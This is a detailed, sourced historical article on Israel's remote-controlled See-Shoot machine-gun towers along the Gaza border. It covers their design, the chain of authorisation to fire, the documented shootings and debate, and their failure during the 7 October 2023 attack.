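# Sentry Tech ("See-Shoot"): Israel's remote-controlled machine-gun towers on the Gaza border

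## Why Israel built the towers and how they work (2005 to 2008)

Sentry Tech is a network of unmanned gun towers along the fence between Israel and the Gaza Strip, the Palestinian territory that the Islamist movement Hamas took over in 2007. Rafael, an arms maker owned by the Israeli state, developed the system, and the Israeli army phased it in from about 2008. Each tower has a machine gun on top, under an armoured cover. The gun sits on a remote weapon station, a powered mount with cameras. A soldier in a control room some kilometres away sees the target on a screen, turns the gun with a joystick and fires it with a button. Armies already used such mounts on armoured vehicles, with the gunner inside the vehicle.

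Rafael sells the system as Sentry Tech. The army, officially the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), calls it Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "sees-shoots", or See-Shoot. Israeli newspapers have also translated the name as "Spot and Strike", as in Greenberg's *IDF unveils recon system*, and other writers use "Spot and Shoot". Two officers, Zalmanovich and Ben Shalom, used the feminine form, Ro'ah-Yorah, in *עמדות פילבוקס* ("Pillbox positions"), published in the army journal *Maarachot*. The feminine suits both the Hebrew word for "system" and the soldiers at the controls, who are women.

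### The case for a remote-controlled border

Until September 2005 Israel kept settlements and troops inside Gaza. After they left, the army had to guard the border from its own side of the fence. The withdrawal took away most of its "depth", the soldiers' word for the ground an attacker must cross before reaching what they are defending. In an interview before the withdrawal, Gabi Ashkenazi, then the outgoing deputy chief of staff, said the army had learned from leaving southern Lebanon in 2000 that it would need technology to "transform depth, which we'll lack, into time" (quoted in Opall-Rome, *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border*, Defense News, 2007). Live pictures sent over a network would give soldiers that time. A man walking towards the fence from 1,500 metres away takes about a quarter of an hour to reach it, so if soldiers spot him when he sets out, they have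 most of that time to decide what to do.

Ashkenazi also wanted fewer soldiers exposed at the fence, saying, "We can't allow ourselves to be sitting ducks." Patrols along the border faced ambushes, snipers and bombs. In March 2008 militants planted a mine without the soldiers at the cameras noticing, according to a press summary by Daily Alert. That November the IDF (2008) announced a significant rise in attempts to place explosives on the fence. Gunmen also attacked fixed posts, including an Israeli watchtower in June 2007 in an attempt to seize soldiers, according to The Guardian's *Israeli bombers strike Gaza after kidnap attempt* (2007). Zalmanovich and Ben Shalom mention in a footnote that the tower was empty in what seems to be the same attack, near the Kissufim crossing.

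The tower was empty because the army was short of soldiers. It was one of the pillboxes, round concrete posts that a contractor had first proposed building from wide sewage pipes in 2001. During the withdrawal, the army moved the pillboxes of Gush Katif, the main settlement bloc in Gaza, to the fence. It couldn't man them all, so local commanders chose which to fill based on how they judged the threat. With the remote-controlled gun, Zalmanovich and Ben Shalom write, the pillbox changed in late 2008 from a manned post into an installation for remote observation and fire.

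The army was also slow to respond to suspects near the border. Women conscripts known as observation soldiers already watched the area through cameras, but they could not fire at suspects themselves. They had to pass the target to a tank, an aircraft or an infantry squad, and by then the person had often gone, according to *Lethal Presence*, an article in the defence trade magazine Defense Update. Egozy noted in *Army to deploy surveillance system near Gaza* that ground patrols needed several minutes to drive to the spot. With a gun on the tower, the soldier who found the target could also fire at it. Officials who spoke to Egozy expected that the army would no longer have to send troops to stop attacks, but an army official in Ynet's *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza* (2008) said the system was not meant to replace soldiers on the ground.

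The towers were one part of a much larger purchase. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying "See-Shoot" RWS Along Gaza* described them as part of Hunter, a $780 million programme by the Israeli company Elbit Systems to modernise the army's command and communications. That sum covers the whole programme, so it doesn't show what a tower cost. Ynet also described See-Shoot in 2007 as part of Elbit's modernisation of the ground forces. The weapon needs a reliable communications network because the gunner is several kilometres from the gun and depends on the network for her picture.

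The towers entered service in 2008, though some accounts give 2007, when they were due to be deployed and were in partial use. According to Defense Update, a prototype was tested in 2004, before the withdrawal that the system was meant to compensate for. In June 2007 Opall-Rome reported that See-Shoot was in its last operational trials and due in place by the end of the summer, and that the government had already let the army's Southern Command use parts of it. But in late March 2008 Ynet reported that only one system was in place, north of the Strip, and that the army had not yet declared it operational. Haaretz's *IDF's newest heroes* (2010), published that March, said the observation soldiers had been fully operational for the past year and a half, or since about autumn 2008, which agrees with the army journal. Even then, the towers may have entered service in two stages. According to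 The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control*, operators at first used them only for surveillance and could open fire with them only later.

### The equipment, from sensor to joystick

See-Shoot added guns to an existing set of sensors. Soldiers rely mainly on cameras. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016), a radio report from the base at Nahal Oz, describes soldiers with three screens each and five views on every screen, who zoom and switch between colour, black-and-white and heat images. Ground sensors and manned and unmanned aircraft provide more information. When fog makes the cameras useless, the soldiers switch to radar. The army added newer radars after its war in Gaza in the winter of 2008 to 2009, so the first towers did without them. Katz (2010), in *IDF unveils upgrades to Gaza defences*, identified these as a model by the Israeli firm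 Elta that covers the full circle without rotating. Elta gives its range as 300 metres to 20 kilometres for a moving person and up to 40 kilometres for a vehicle, but detecting movement at such distances does not identify who is moving.

Each tower is about 4.5 metres tall and under two metres across, according to StrategyPage's *Iron Man Is Jewish* (2008). A metal dome or folding armoured shield on top protects the gun from weather, vandals and bullets until the operator opens it from the control room. The gun sits on a mount from Rafael's Samson family of remote weapon stations. Defense Update identifies it as the Mini-Samson, and Defense Industry Daily as the lighter Samson Jr.

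Which mount the towers use depends on the gun, and accounts differ on that too. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* gives a 7.62 mm machine gun, the calibre of an ordinary infantry machine gun. The army's weekly, cited in the same Defense News article, gives a heavy 0.5-inch (12.7 mm) gun. So does Haaretz's *Lethal joysticks* (2010), whose reporter watched trainees work a tower in the Negev desert. Defense Update and StrategyPage allow for both. The heavy gun is very probably the standard one, since the army and a visitor to its training base are the best placed to know, though some towers may have carried the smaller gun. A heavy gun also favours the Mini-Samson, because the Samson Jr. is built for lighter weapons.

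The spacing of the towers also suggests that they carried the heavy gun. Haaretz reported a tower "every few kilometers", while other articles of 2010 reported one every few hundred metres. StrategyPage calculated that 16 or 17 towers, or one about every three kilometres, could cover the whole 51-kilometre border if the heavy gun reaches 2,000 metres. It gave the 7.62 mm gun a range of only 800 metres, so light guns at that spacing would leave about 1.4 kilometres of fence out of range between each pair of towers. Haaretz had access to the army's instructors, and its figure fits the weapon its reporter saw. The shorter interval may come from counting every pillbox on the fence, armed or not, but that is a guess.

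Press reports say the guns create a no-go zone of 1 to 1.5 kilometres inside Gaza, less than the 2,000-metre range that StrategyPage gives for the weapon. Much of the difference comes from the spacing of the towers. A gun can reach two kilometres straight ahead, but midway between two towers three kilometres apart, which is 1.5 kilometres to the side of each gun, it can reach only about 1.3 kilometres beyond the fence (the square root of 2² minus 1.5²). The guns therefore cover a continuous belt about 1.3 kilometres deep on flat, open ground. Houses, trees and folds in the land would make it shallower.

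Missiles would have extended the zone to several kilometres, but the machine gun is the only weapon that reporters saw. Reports from the time do not support the claim in some summaries that each tower included the Spike, a guided anti-tank missile that Rafael also makes. According to Defense News, Southern Command was only considering the missile in 2007. Defense Update wrote that observers "can also employ" Spike, which does not show that any were installed on the border. A 2010 article reprinted by Socialist Viewpoint said Rafael was still developing a missile-firing version.

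A camera to the right of the gun shows the operator the target in a crosshair, and a sound link lets her hear the shots. Haaretz quoted a 20-year-old operator, Bar Keren, describing the effect of the sound: "Wow, I've fired now." Fibre-optic cable carries the pictures to an observation control room and her commands back to the gun. Each of the four battalion headquarters along the border has one of these rooms, where the operator sits on a raised platform among additional screens. Defense Update reports that soldiers can also work the gun by hand at the tower if necessary.

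### From detection to a gun on the target

Cameras, ground sensors and radar detect people inside Gaza who walk towards the fence and into the restricted strip, where soldiers may shoot those who enter. This step can be automated. StrategyPage's *Robots Take Over the Danger Zone* (2007) credited software that detects people in video with making this whole class of weapon possible. Reporters who visited the control rooms describe young women searching the pictures by eye for hours. Probably both happen, but the available accounts don't show how many alerts begin with software and how many with a soldier.

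The observation soldier then decides to mark the man's position, and the computer distributes the mark. At Nahal Oz in 2016, the soldier did this by placing a red diamond on the screen, which set off a siren in the room and showed the position on a map that everyone there could see. The data went up the chain of command or out to soldiers in the field.

Next she has to work out who he is. She looks at how he walks and what he is carrying, and compares him with the farmers and other regulars she knows from months of watching the same land. The army uses the term "incrimination" for the judgement that a person is a threat who may be shot at. No account from these years describes a machine helping to make that judgement. Her officers then decide whether to use the tower.

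The seat on the platform stays empty until that order comes. A qualified soldier then sits down and opens the dome. According to Defense Update, the gun swings towards the "designated target", and because one operator can control several stations, she may aim more than one gun at it. Haaretz describes small movements of the joystick that aim the barrel. The two accounts are consistent if the motors make the large turn towards a position the network has supplied and the soldier does the fine aiming, though neither says so. They also differ on the order of events. In Haaretz, the trainees recite that they have permission, then work the safety catch, then aim. In Defense Update, the gun is already turning before anyone approves the shot. In both versions, the last step is for a soldier with permission to fire to press the button.

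This makes See-Shoot, as the army fielded it, a weapon with a human in the loop, meaning that it cannot fire at a target until a person decides that it should. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A gun that turns itself towards a point on a map is not autonomous so long as people choose the point and fire the shot. Defense Industry Daily compared the towers with a South Korean sentry robot and wrote that they still required a human to fire, "for now".

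## Who decides to fire, and whom the towers have shot (2008 to September 2023)

Most of what is publicly known about how the army decides to fire a tower's gun comes from one July 2010 article by Anshel Pfeffer of Haaretz. He watched trainees at a desert base and interviewed their officers, who described the procedure the army taught. Soldiers at the fence may not always have followed it.

### The chain of authorisation

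An observation soldier who sees someone suspicious alerts her shift commander, who comes to look at the same screen. If the shift commander thinks there is an incident, she reports it to the battalion's operations room, where officers decide whether to use the tower. Only the battalion commander or his deputy can authorise fire. Major Uri Avital, a department head in the Field Intelligence Corps, said the commander often comes to look at the screen before deciding. Otherwise, he presumably relies on what his officers tell him.

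The army uses the word "incrimination" for two parts of this process. Haaretz applied it to the observation soldier's job of telling civilians from attackers. Avital used it for the battalion commander's authorisation, which the operator Bar Keren said she could only recommend. The soldier reports what she sees, and the commander decides whether that justifies shooting, but he depends heavily on her. Avital called her "the professional, the authority".

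Even after the commander gives the order, the operator can't fire alone. The gun has two safety catches, and an officer in the adjacent operations room controls one of them. This protects against a soldier who acts rashly or misunderstands an order. It protects much less against mistakes caused by an unclear picture, because the observation soldier, her shift commander and the battalion commander all judge the person from the same camera.

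Haaretz called the procedure complex but said it took less than two minutes. A person walks about 200 metres in two minutes, so a man first noticed 300 metres from the fence would still be about 100 metres from it when permission arrived. A patrol that needed several minutes to drive there would probably be too late. But troops who go to the spot can see a person up close and call out to him. *See-Shoot-Cry* (Vodka, 2010) reports that troops did this before the posts had guns.

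The commander can also use the tower without shooting anyone. Sometimes he only has the dome opened, which exposes the gun. "The Palestinians have already learned what to expect afterward," Avital said. He can also order a shot near the person to scare him away.

### The operators

In 2010 See-Shoot was the only weapon in the Israeli army that only women operated. Haaretz gave the reason as "manpower considerations". Cook (2010) wrote in *Remote-controlled killing*, a longer version of his article in The National, that the army was short of men for its combat units. Shlomo Brom, a retired general, told Cook that women could do this work without breaking the social taboo on risking their lives. An officer at Nahal Oz told JTA, a Jewish news agency, that the women were safer in the control room. The army also already had women watching the cameras, so it could add the gun to their work without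 finding new people.

The operators were mostly 19 or 20. The army chose them from observation soldiers with at least a year's experience around Gaza, especially those who had taken a commanders' course. They already knew the land in detail. JTA reported that the soldiers at Nahal Oz covered 40 square kilometres of Gaza, divided into ten sections, and that each soldier scanned her own section for four hours at a time.

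The course on the gun itself lasted one week, since the women had already trained in surveillance. They spent two of those days in a psychological workshop, discussing stress and their fears with the base's organisational consultant. The army had looked for a foreign force with similar experience to learn from and found none. By mid-2010 it had also decided that operators should talk to mental health officers after the course, which suggests it no longer thought the workshop was enough. Shir Chekhov, a 19-year-old soldier posted opposite southern Gaza, told Haaretz that surveillance was familiar work, "but it's different when you can also kill the terrorist."

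### Incrimination in the restricted strip

When the first system went up in 2008, an officer told Ynet, "We will be able to distinguish between terrorists and innocent civilians." Soldiers can more easily judge people by their walk and what they carry when watching a farmer they see in the same field every morning than when watching a stranger. *Between the Fence and a Hard Place* (2010), by the UN agencies OCHA and WFP, reported that growing numbers of people were going to the land near the fence to gather rubble and scrap metal for recycling. On a screen, a stranger digging in the ground and carrying away metal can look much like someone planting a bomb.

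One of them was Mohammed Abu Wardeh, aged 22, who went to the ruined Erez industrial area on 15 May 2010 with his younger brother and a donkey cart. Between 200 and 300 people were already there, many displaying white cloths to show they were civilians. Soldiers fired intermittent warning shots. Later, as Abu Wardeh tried to climb out of a shallow pit about 400 metres from the fence, a bullet went through his right leg. OCHA and WFP do not identify the weapon, so this can't be counted as a tower shooting, but it shows the kind of scene an observation soldier had to judge.

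The army had reasons to distrust appearances. In May 2010 a bomb exploded on a donkey-drawn wagon near the fence, and the IDF's *Booby trapped donkey-drawn wagon used in attempted attack* called this another attempt to use farm work as cover. In June 2009 gunmen had approached the fence near Nahal Oz with horses carrying explosives. Residents told OCHA and WFP that they were more likely to be shot at if they brought a donkey cart, were men, wore a veil, went in a group of four to six, or went between dusk and dawn or in fog. These are residents' beliefs, and nobody has tested them against shooting data. Still, the warning about fog fits what is known about the equipment, since radar can't show what a person is carrying.

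Being correctly identified does not always protect a civilian either. After two bombing attempts in December 2010, the IDF said it would not allow anyone next to the fence, because armed groups used civilians there as cover. Under that policy, soldiers may drive away someone they know to be a farmer. OCHA and WFP found that soldiers mostly enforced the restrictions with warning shots, which local organisations estimated happened almost daily.

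The limits of this restricted strip were unclear to the people who farmed it. Until November 2008 the army mostly enforced a depth of 300 metres. After a ceasefire with Hamas broke down that month, the army began extending the strip to between 1,000 and 1,500 metres. Leaflets the air force dropped in May 2009 still gave the depth as 300 metres, and the army did not mark the boundary on the ground. OCHA and WFP estimated from residents' accounts that entry was completely forbidden within 500 metres of the fence. Farther out, soldiers fired often but unpredictably. The whole strip took up about 17 per cent of Gaza's land and 35 per cent of its farmland, and the restrictions affected some 113,000 people.

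The wider strip reaches about as far as the towers' guns, and the army extended it at about the time the towers became fully operational. The timing doesn't prove that the towers caused the change, because the ceasefire had just collapsed and tanks and aircraft could already fire that far. But the towers let the army enforce the wider strip all day without sending soldiers to the fence. Farmers reported that the army also kept the view clear by levelling any crop taller than about 80 centimetres, and that many of them switched to wheat and barley as a result.

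### The record of shootings

The army refused to tell Haaretz how many people the operators had shot. The newspaper wrote that the number "apparently reaches several dozens", without giving a source. Cook repeated the estimate as the number of Palestinians killed, but Haaretz had written "shot", which includes the wounded. Philip Alston, then the UN investigator on extrajudicial executions, also wrote in a 2010 report to the General Assembly that the system had shot dozens of people. His source was an earlier Haaretz article, from March, which said more broadly that dozens of militants "have been hit after being identified by the spotters". That figure is not a count of tower shootings, because tanks, aircraft and infantry also fire at people whom the observation soldiers find.

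Alston listed three incidents. The first reported killing appeared to date from December 2008, during Israel's war in Gaza. The best documented incident took place on 26 December 2009, when observation soldiers spotted four men near the fence in northern Gaza. According to Greenberg's *Explosive devices found near Gaza border*, an "automatic firing system" shot them, and the army then sent aircraft and infantry. Three of the men died, and the fourth was injured. The system was See-Shoot, and although Greenberg called it automatic, a woman officer was operating it.

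Accounts differ on which weapon killed the three men. According to an army account in The Jerusalem Post, the tower killed two of them and wounded the third before a helicopter arrived. Shabi (2009), in *Gaza ceasefire in jeopardy as six Palestinians are shot*, attributed all three deaths to an airstrike. The Jerusalem Post's version is more persuasive because it gives the order of events and the army was describing its own weapon. The helicopter probably killed the third man, which would explain why Cook wrote that the army had admitted using the tower to kill "at least two".

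The two sides also disagreed about who the men were. The army said they were on their way to attack, and that soldiers had found three explosive devices in the same area. Greenberg later reported that the soldiers had also found a ladder and ropes. Palestinians said the men were labourers trying to enter Israel to find work, or were looking for scrap in a destroyed building. Labourers could have used a ladder and ropes as well as attackers could, so the army's case depends on the explosives. These are serious evidence, but the published accounts link them to the men mainly because they were found in the same area, and do not say that the men were carrying them.

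Alston's third incident, a shooting on 1 March 2010, may not have involved a tower. Alston attributed one death and four injuries to the system, citing Ynet's *Palestinians*, in which sources in Gaza said that an Israeli force had fired on a group near the town of Beit Lahiya. The sources did not know whether the casualties were farmers or gunmen. But the Institute for Palestine Studies' chronology, *Monday, March 1, 2010*, records that soldiers near Beit Lahiya fired four flechette rounds that day at armed Palestinians 700 metres from the border, killing one and wounding another. A tower's machine gun can't fire these shells, which scatter thousands of metal darts. Unless there were two deadly shootings near the town that day, a tower probably did not cause this death.

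The UN's casualty figures cover every weapon the army used, with no separate count for the remote-controlled guns. Between the end of the war in January 2009 and the end of July 2010, OCHA recorded that the army killed 22 civilians in the restricted areas, six of them children, and injured another 146. The injured included nine fishermen, because the figures also cover restricted waters. In the same period, 41 militants died in or near the restricted areas. OCHA and WFP wrote that the army "often" used the remote-controlled guns to shoot at people who entered these areas.

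Flechettes killed at least two civilians in July 2010, so the towers could have killed at most 20 of the 22 civilians OCHA recorded, and possibly none. This limit is rough because it depends on OCHA having correctly distinguished civilians from militants, which is disputed for the men shot in December 2009.

After 2010 the public record becomes even thinner. OCHA's *The Humanitarian Monitor* (2010) reported that the army shot and injured five civilians working in the restricted areas that August, without specifying a weapon. The Algemeiner's *IDF Thwarts Terror Attempt* (February 2011) described "an IDF force" firing at militants who were trying to plant explosives, and hitting three. That wording does not rule out a tower. The article also reported about 100 "terror-related incidents" near the fence in 2010. Haaretz wrote in March 2010 that in almost all the actions the army announced against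 militants spotted inside Gaza, observation soldiers detected them first and even did the shooting. If that is right, the towers fired in many incidents that nobody has publicly attributed to them.

It is also unclear whether the towers have fired on protesters. In April 2010 soldiers killed a 21-year-old Palestinian demonstrator and wounded Bianca Zammit, a Maltese activist who was filming, in separate incidents at protests in the strip. Cook could not establish whether the army had used See-Shoot against such demonstrations. The guns were still on the fence in 2016, when Emily Harris of the American broadcaster NPR photographed one near Nahal Oz for the report that Michigan Public carried. Much larger protests began in March 2018, and soldiers shot many Palestinians at the fence. Most of that fire came from snipers, and it is not publicly known whether any came from the towers.

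Without a count from the army, outsiders cannot work out what share of the people shot from the towers were civilians, whether the towers caused more or fewer mistaken shootings than the patrols and tanks they partly replaced, or how often battalion commanders refused permission to fire. Alston argued in his report that responsibility is generally easy to establish when people control a weapon remotely and decide to fire it. It should be easy under the army's procedure, which requires a named commander to approve each shot. But to hold anyone responsible, a family in Gaza would first have to learn that the bullet came from a tower.

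### The "PlayStation" dispute

In June 2010 Alston warned that killing people from far away could lead to a "Playstation" mentality. He was talking about American drone strikes, according to Reuters' *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings* (2010). Cook applied the warning to the towers a month later. Alston's later report to the General Assembly discussed both the towers and the danger that operators who were not at physical risk might become more willing to use force. Its example of that danger was again drone operators.

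The officers who spoke to Haaretz rejected the comparison to a video game. Colonel Tal Braun, who commanded the Field Intelligence School, said he did not want the soldiers to feel that they were playing on a PlayStation, and that he had never seen an operator gloat over a killing. He said they fired in line with the army's orders for opening fire in the sector, though Haaretz did not report what those orders allowed. Avital said an operator was "not at all cut off". She could hear the company commander breathing over the radio as he ran, and if a soldier she was directing died, she felt as though she had been there. Keren compared the joystick to a PlayStation's but said using it to kill was "no simple matter".

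Research on other soldiers gives the officers some support. For *"A Room of One's Own" in the IDF?*, Harel (2021) interviewed Israeli women who had served in war rooms near the front, and one said she saw more than the soldiers in the field. E-International Relations' *Drones and Video Games* quotes an American drone operator who compared the work to a computer game, "Except with real consequences". It also argues that critics are wrong to treat callous detachment as the main problem.

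But Avital's examples are about closeness to Israeli soldiers. An operator who hears them running and being shot at may become more willing to fire at a figure on the screen. Braun also told Haaretz that no graduate of the course had failed to shoot when required. That addresses a commander's worry that a 19-year-old might freeze, but Alston worried that operators would fire too readily.

Distance could also make soldiers more careful. A soldier in a pillbox who sees a man approaching may shoot because she fears for her life, while an operator several kilometres away can wait. Alston's report made a similar point about robots, which might use force more sparingly because they don't need to protect themselves. With See-Shoot, the battalion commander's caution matters most because he decides whether to fire, and he may be just as far from the danger as the operator.

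Recordings of the shootings, and of the times when a commander refused permission, would help to settle the argument. Alston asked for unmanned weapons to have recording systems so that investigators could examine alleged abuses. The army had at least some recordings. In March 2010 it released See-Shoot footage for the first time, a clip of the December 2009 shooting, for which the officer at the controls was due to receive a presidential commendation.

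## 7 October 2023 and the border since

By October 2023 the towers had been in service for about fifteen years. An officer who commanded observation soldiers at Yiftach, a base near the northern end of the border, called See-Shoot an amazing tool but "a bit old", and said the army had wanted to retire it. Rotlevy, Harel and Daphna-Tekoah (2024) recorded her account in *Women Soldiers in War Rooms on the Gaza Front*, an oral history based on dozens of anonymous interviews with soldiers, commanders and bereaved parents. A soldier from Nahal Oz told them that technicians often put off repairs, including to the guns, because they had too much work or the army expected sniper fire. It is not publicly known how many guns were already out of order on the morning of the attack.

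### The drone attack

Hamas opened the attack at 6:29 a.m. with a barrage of rockets. At about the same time, dozens of drones dropped small explosives on the observation towers and gun positions, according to The Jerusalem Post. *Life and Death in the Hands of the Drone* (Antebi and Yanko-Avikasis, 2023) describes pictures Hamas published that day of drones landing on army observation posts and on the generators at the foot of communications masts. Ground forces followed within minutes. *Iron Swords* (Férey and Néron-Bancel, 2025) puts them at nearly 3,800 men, who broke through the border in more than sixty places.

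The drones destroyed most of the See-Shoot towers, according to *השאלטר שפתח את השער לחמאס* ("The switch that opened the gate to Hamas"; Levi, 2026), an investigation for the Israeli news site Mako. There appears to be no official count. Press reports on the army's inquiries into the fighting at Nahal Oz, Yiftach and Erez do not give one, and the number of guns at Yiftach is withheld in the oral history. But the officer from Yiftach said that all but one of hers went down, which is consistent with Levi's account.

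Hamas had shown signs of interest in the equipment. Journalists told Rotlevy and her colleagues that from about 2 a.m. that night there were repeated attempts to bring down the border cameras. Senior officers were discussing other warning signs from Gaza at the time, but nobody put the observation soldiers on alert. A Haaretz editorial reprinted in the oral history lists warnings the soldiers themselves had sent, including reports of Hamas's drone activity in the preceding months and, separately, of a foretaste of the cameras being disabled.

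### The guns that fired

An observation soldier from Nahal Oz told the oral historians that Shir Eilat, the officer in charge of the observation soldiers there, used See-Shoot to kill several attackers before the system stopped working. Maya Desiatnik, the only observation soldier to escape from the base's control room, said the same in a television interview that the historians quote. She said that Eilat was trying to calm her soldiers while firing.

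Eilat had at most 37 minutes to use the remote posts, and probably far less. *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, a Ynetnews report on the army's inquiry into the fall of the base, says an observation soldier spotted the first attackers at 6:31. At 7:08 Eilat heard gunmen near the door and ordered her soldiers to leave their positions. Levi writes that the drones had silenced the remote posts in the opening minutes. The inquiry also criticised the army for leaving the watchtowers around the base empty, with their machine guns locked in storage. Those were ordinary guard posts for soldiers to stand in, separate from See-Shoot.

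Ynetnews' *IDF probe reveals heroic last stand against elite Hamas terrorists*, on the army's inquiry into Yiftach and Erez, reports that an observation soldier saw attackers escaping in a stolen Humvee and killed them with a remote-controlled heavy machine gun before they reached Gaza. These shots, the best documented of the day, may have come from the one gun still working at Yiftach, but that is a guess because Ynetnews places the incident only "elsewhere" in the sector.

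The operator in the north risked hitting captured soldiers. Near Nahal Oz, helicopter pilots also found a stolen Humvee, but they held their fire because captured soldiers might be inside. Ynetnews does not explain how she ruled out that risk. For fifteen years observation soldiers had tried to tell attackers from farmers, and now they also had to consider whether they were aiming at Israelis.

What happened further south is less clear. Soldiers who described that morning in the Kissufim and Kerem Shalom control rooms talked about the cameras but not the guns. At Kissufim, every sensor but one failed. A commander used the last working screen to help direct fire at men approaching the base, although a power cut had unlocked the electric emergency door to her room.

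### Why the system failed

The towers had no protection from above, and the operator had to open the dome to shoot, which exposed the gun. Liran Antebi, a drone specialist at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, had warned for years about attacks by small drones. But she said in the interview carried by The Jerusalem Post that she had not thought of the observation posts as a target, because she had not realised "that these towers were not protected in any way".

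The drones could also make undamaged guns useless by hitting generators at the communications masts, which cut the towers' link to the control room. Antebi and Yanko-Avikasis write that the attack paralysed the communications network along the border and left troops with critical blind spots. At Yiftach, attackers damaged the electricity supply to the camera masts, which then ran on generators. These needed refuelling after about a day, but nobody could go out to refuel them while gunmen were still around the base. In principle, a soldier could have operated a gun by hand at the tower, but the army had designed the system to work without anyone there.

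The operators were within easy reach of the attackers. Hamas attacked every control room on the border, including the one at Nahal Oz, about 700 metres from the fence, where the door did not lock from the inside. Around noon attackers set fire to the building, and most of the soldiers sheltering there died in the flames or smoke. The army lost 53 soldiers at the base, including 16 observation soldiers. At Kerem Shalom a sergeant screamed at the soldiers with her to bolt the control room's heavy steel doors, and the attackers did not get in. An earlier commander had made the soldiers there remove the outside handle, which could have opened the lock.

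The importance of these causes varied by location. At Nahal Oz the guns would have lost their operators by 7:08 even if every tower had survived. Damage to the towers and their links mattered more at Yiftach, Kissufim and Kerem Shalom, where the control rooms held out and the soldiers kept working. Most of the cameras at Yiftach still worked, and one commander there watched kidnappings on the screens. She wanted a helicopter or other aircraft to stop them, but none was available. Without the guns, her soldiers could see the enemy but had to rely on others to shoot, as they had before 2008.

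The army had also prepared for a much smaller attack. An officer told Rotlevy and her colleagues that her soldiers had trained for 12 to 15 infiltrators at one point on the fence. Exercises included several raids, but these came one after another. By Férey and Néron-Bancel's figures, an average of about 60 men came through each breach, almost everywhere at once. StrategyPage once calculated that 16 or 17 towers would cover the border. If there were that many, each would have faced three or four breaches and more than 200 attackers.

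Getting permission to fire normally took up to two minutes. The table compares this with the time an attacker needs to cross the last 300 metres to the fence. The crossing times are rough estimates based on assumed speeds and don't include breaking through the fence.

| Way of crossing | Assumed speed | Time to cover 300 metres | Distance covered in two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 6 km/h | 3 minutes | 200 metres |
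| Running | 15 km/h | 72 seconds | 500 metres |
| Motorcycle | 45 km/h | 24 seconds | 1,500 metres |

The procedure therefore works against someone walking. A runner reaches the fence before permission arrives, and by then a motorcyclist who finds a gap could be more than a kilometre inside Israel. In practice, the soldiers often had less than 300 metres of warning. A runner covers 200 metres in 48 seconds, and a soldier from Nahal Oz said that her system normally raised an alert when someone was 150 or 200 metres from the fence, and sometimes only at 50 metres when the software failed.

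Accounts of the morning support the calculation. At Yiftach, about half a minute after the sirens started, a soldier saw a man at the fence carrying what turned out to be an explosive frame for breaching it. Some twenty seconds later, another camera showed a tractor lifting the fence. At Nahal Oz, two minutes passed between the first sighting and the first reported explosion at the barrier. If a soldier had asked at 6:31 for permission to fire, it might have arrived just as the fence blew up.

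Identifying who was hostile was probably easier than usual in those first minutes. The commander at Yiftach said that people in Gaza normally disappeared from view when the sirens went off, so anyone at the fence stood out. Getting permission to fire was harder. Under the procedure Haaretz described in 2010, only the battalion commander or his deputy could authorise a shot. At Nahal Oz the battalion commander was at home for the weekend. His deputy went out to fight, and a bullet hit him in the head at about 6:50. Ten minutes later the brigade commander put a company commander in charge of the battalion, but the company commander was fighting from an armoured vehicle and could not see the operator's screen.

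It is not publicly known whether the army relaxed the procedure that morning. Eilat may have received permission from the deputy before he left, or decided for herself. If the gun still had its second safety catch in the operations room next door, at least one other person must have agreed. Other soldiers kept asking for permission to fire. The commander of a mortar section did so at 6:49, twenty minutes into the attack, according to Ynetnews. The investigators saw this as a sign of how slowly soldiers grasped what was happening, because they had trained that way.

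### The interceptors that were switched off

The army had equipment on the border that might have stopped some of the drones. Levi reports that ten Goshawk systems, which catch drones in nets, stood along the fence that morning. The Israeli company Robotican had built them for this kind of threat, and Israel had tested them with the Americans in 2021. But in September 2023 the air force and the Gaza Division, which was responsible for the border, decided that there was "no drone threat" and that electronic warfare, which jams a drone's signals, would be enough, so they switched the Goshawks off. Two weeks after the attack, civilian engineers went in under fire to recover four of them from two outposts. Passing gunmen had riddled the machines at one outpost with bullets.

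The September decision is hard to understand. Levi writes that by 2021 Hamas already had simple drones that dropped explosives on tanks and on See-Shoot guns. About four months before the attack, the army held a drill on the Gaza border that simulated a Hamas drone striking a combat team. In 2017 and 2021 the State Comptroller, Israel's government auditor, reported gaps in the country's defences against drones. Antebi had studied the subject since 2013. Defence officials told her that a few drones would add little to the threat from large numbers of rockets, and she answered that drones could strike precisely. In February 2023 she and Amikam Norkin, a former air force commander, urged Israel to treat drones as a separate layer of air defence.

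Hamas may have encouraged the mistake. Antebi believes it kept its drones out of the protests at the fence because it wanted the world to see a weak side fighting with kites and balloons. Her admission about the towers also shows the limits of the earlier warnings. The specialists had described the weapon correctly, but the reports of what looked like practice against the cameras had come from the observation soldiers.

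Levi claims that working Goshawks could have saved about half of the remote observation and gun posts, or 80 to 90 per cent in a more optimistic scenario. He cites no source for these figures, and they look too high. Ten systems on a border of at least 51 kilometres come to about one every five kilometres, and the engineers found four of them at two outposts, which suggests that the army had grouped them around bases and left long stretches uncovered. Each system would also have had to deal with several drones within minutes. Antebi and Yanko-Avikasis point out that small drones are hard for most radars to detect because they fly low and slowly and give off little heat.

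The Goshawks might have saved some towers near their outposts, and one or two more working guns could have made a difference at a nearby breach. But this would not have saved the control room at Nahal Oz, and any surviving gun would still have needed power and a link to an operator.

### The border since

The officer from Yiftach said that the army tried to repair the old guns during the war and got one of hers working again shortly before she left the service, by the summer of 2024 at the latest. Her soldiers used it often, mostly to drive people away with warning shots but sometimes to hit them. Gunmen hiding in the dunes had kept fighting near the base for about two weeks after the attack, so a gun that soldiers could fire remotely was still useful.

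The line the soldiers watch moved inside Gaza under the ceasefire of October 2025, when Israeli troops withdrew to the Yellow Line. In August 2026 observation soldiers from two sectors said that they saw suspects and Hamas fighters approach this line every day, but that troops had trouble getting approval to act, according to Arutz 7's *ממש כמו לפני 7 באוקטובר* (2026) ("Just like before 7 October"). They were describing troops in general and did not mention the towers. Guns on the old towers cannot reach the line where it is more than two kilometres from the fence.

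The army is also moving the operators. The Nahal Oz control room now operates from Re'im, a larger base farther from the border, where Spector (2026) spent a night shift for *התצפיתניות בגבול עזה מדברות* ("The observation soldiers on the Gaza border speak"). Re'im is safer, but Hamas attacked it too on 7 October, and soldiers there held a shelter door shut for twelve hours with a pair of uniform trousers tied to the handle.

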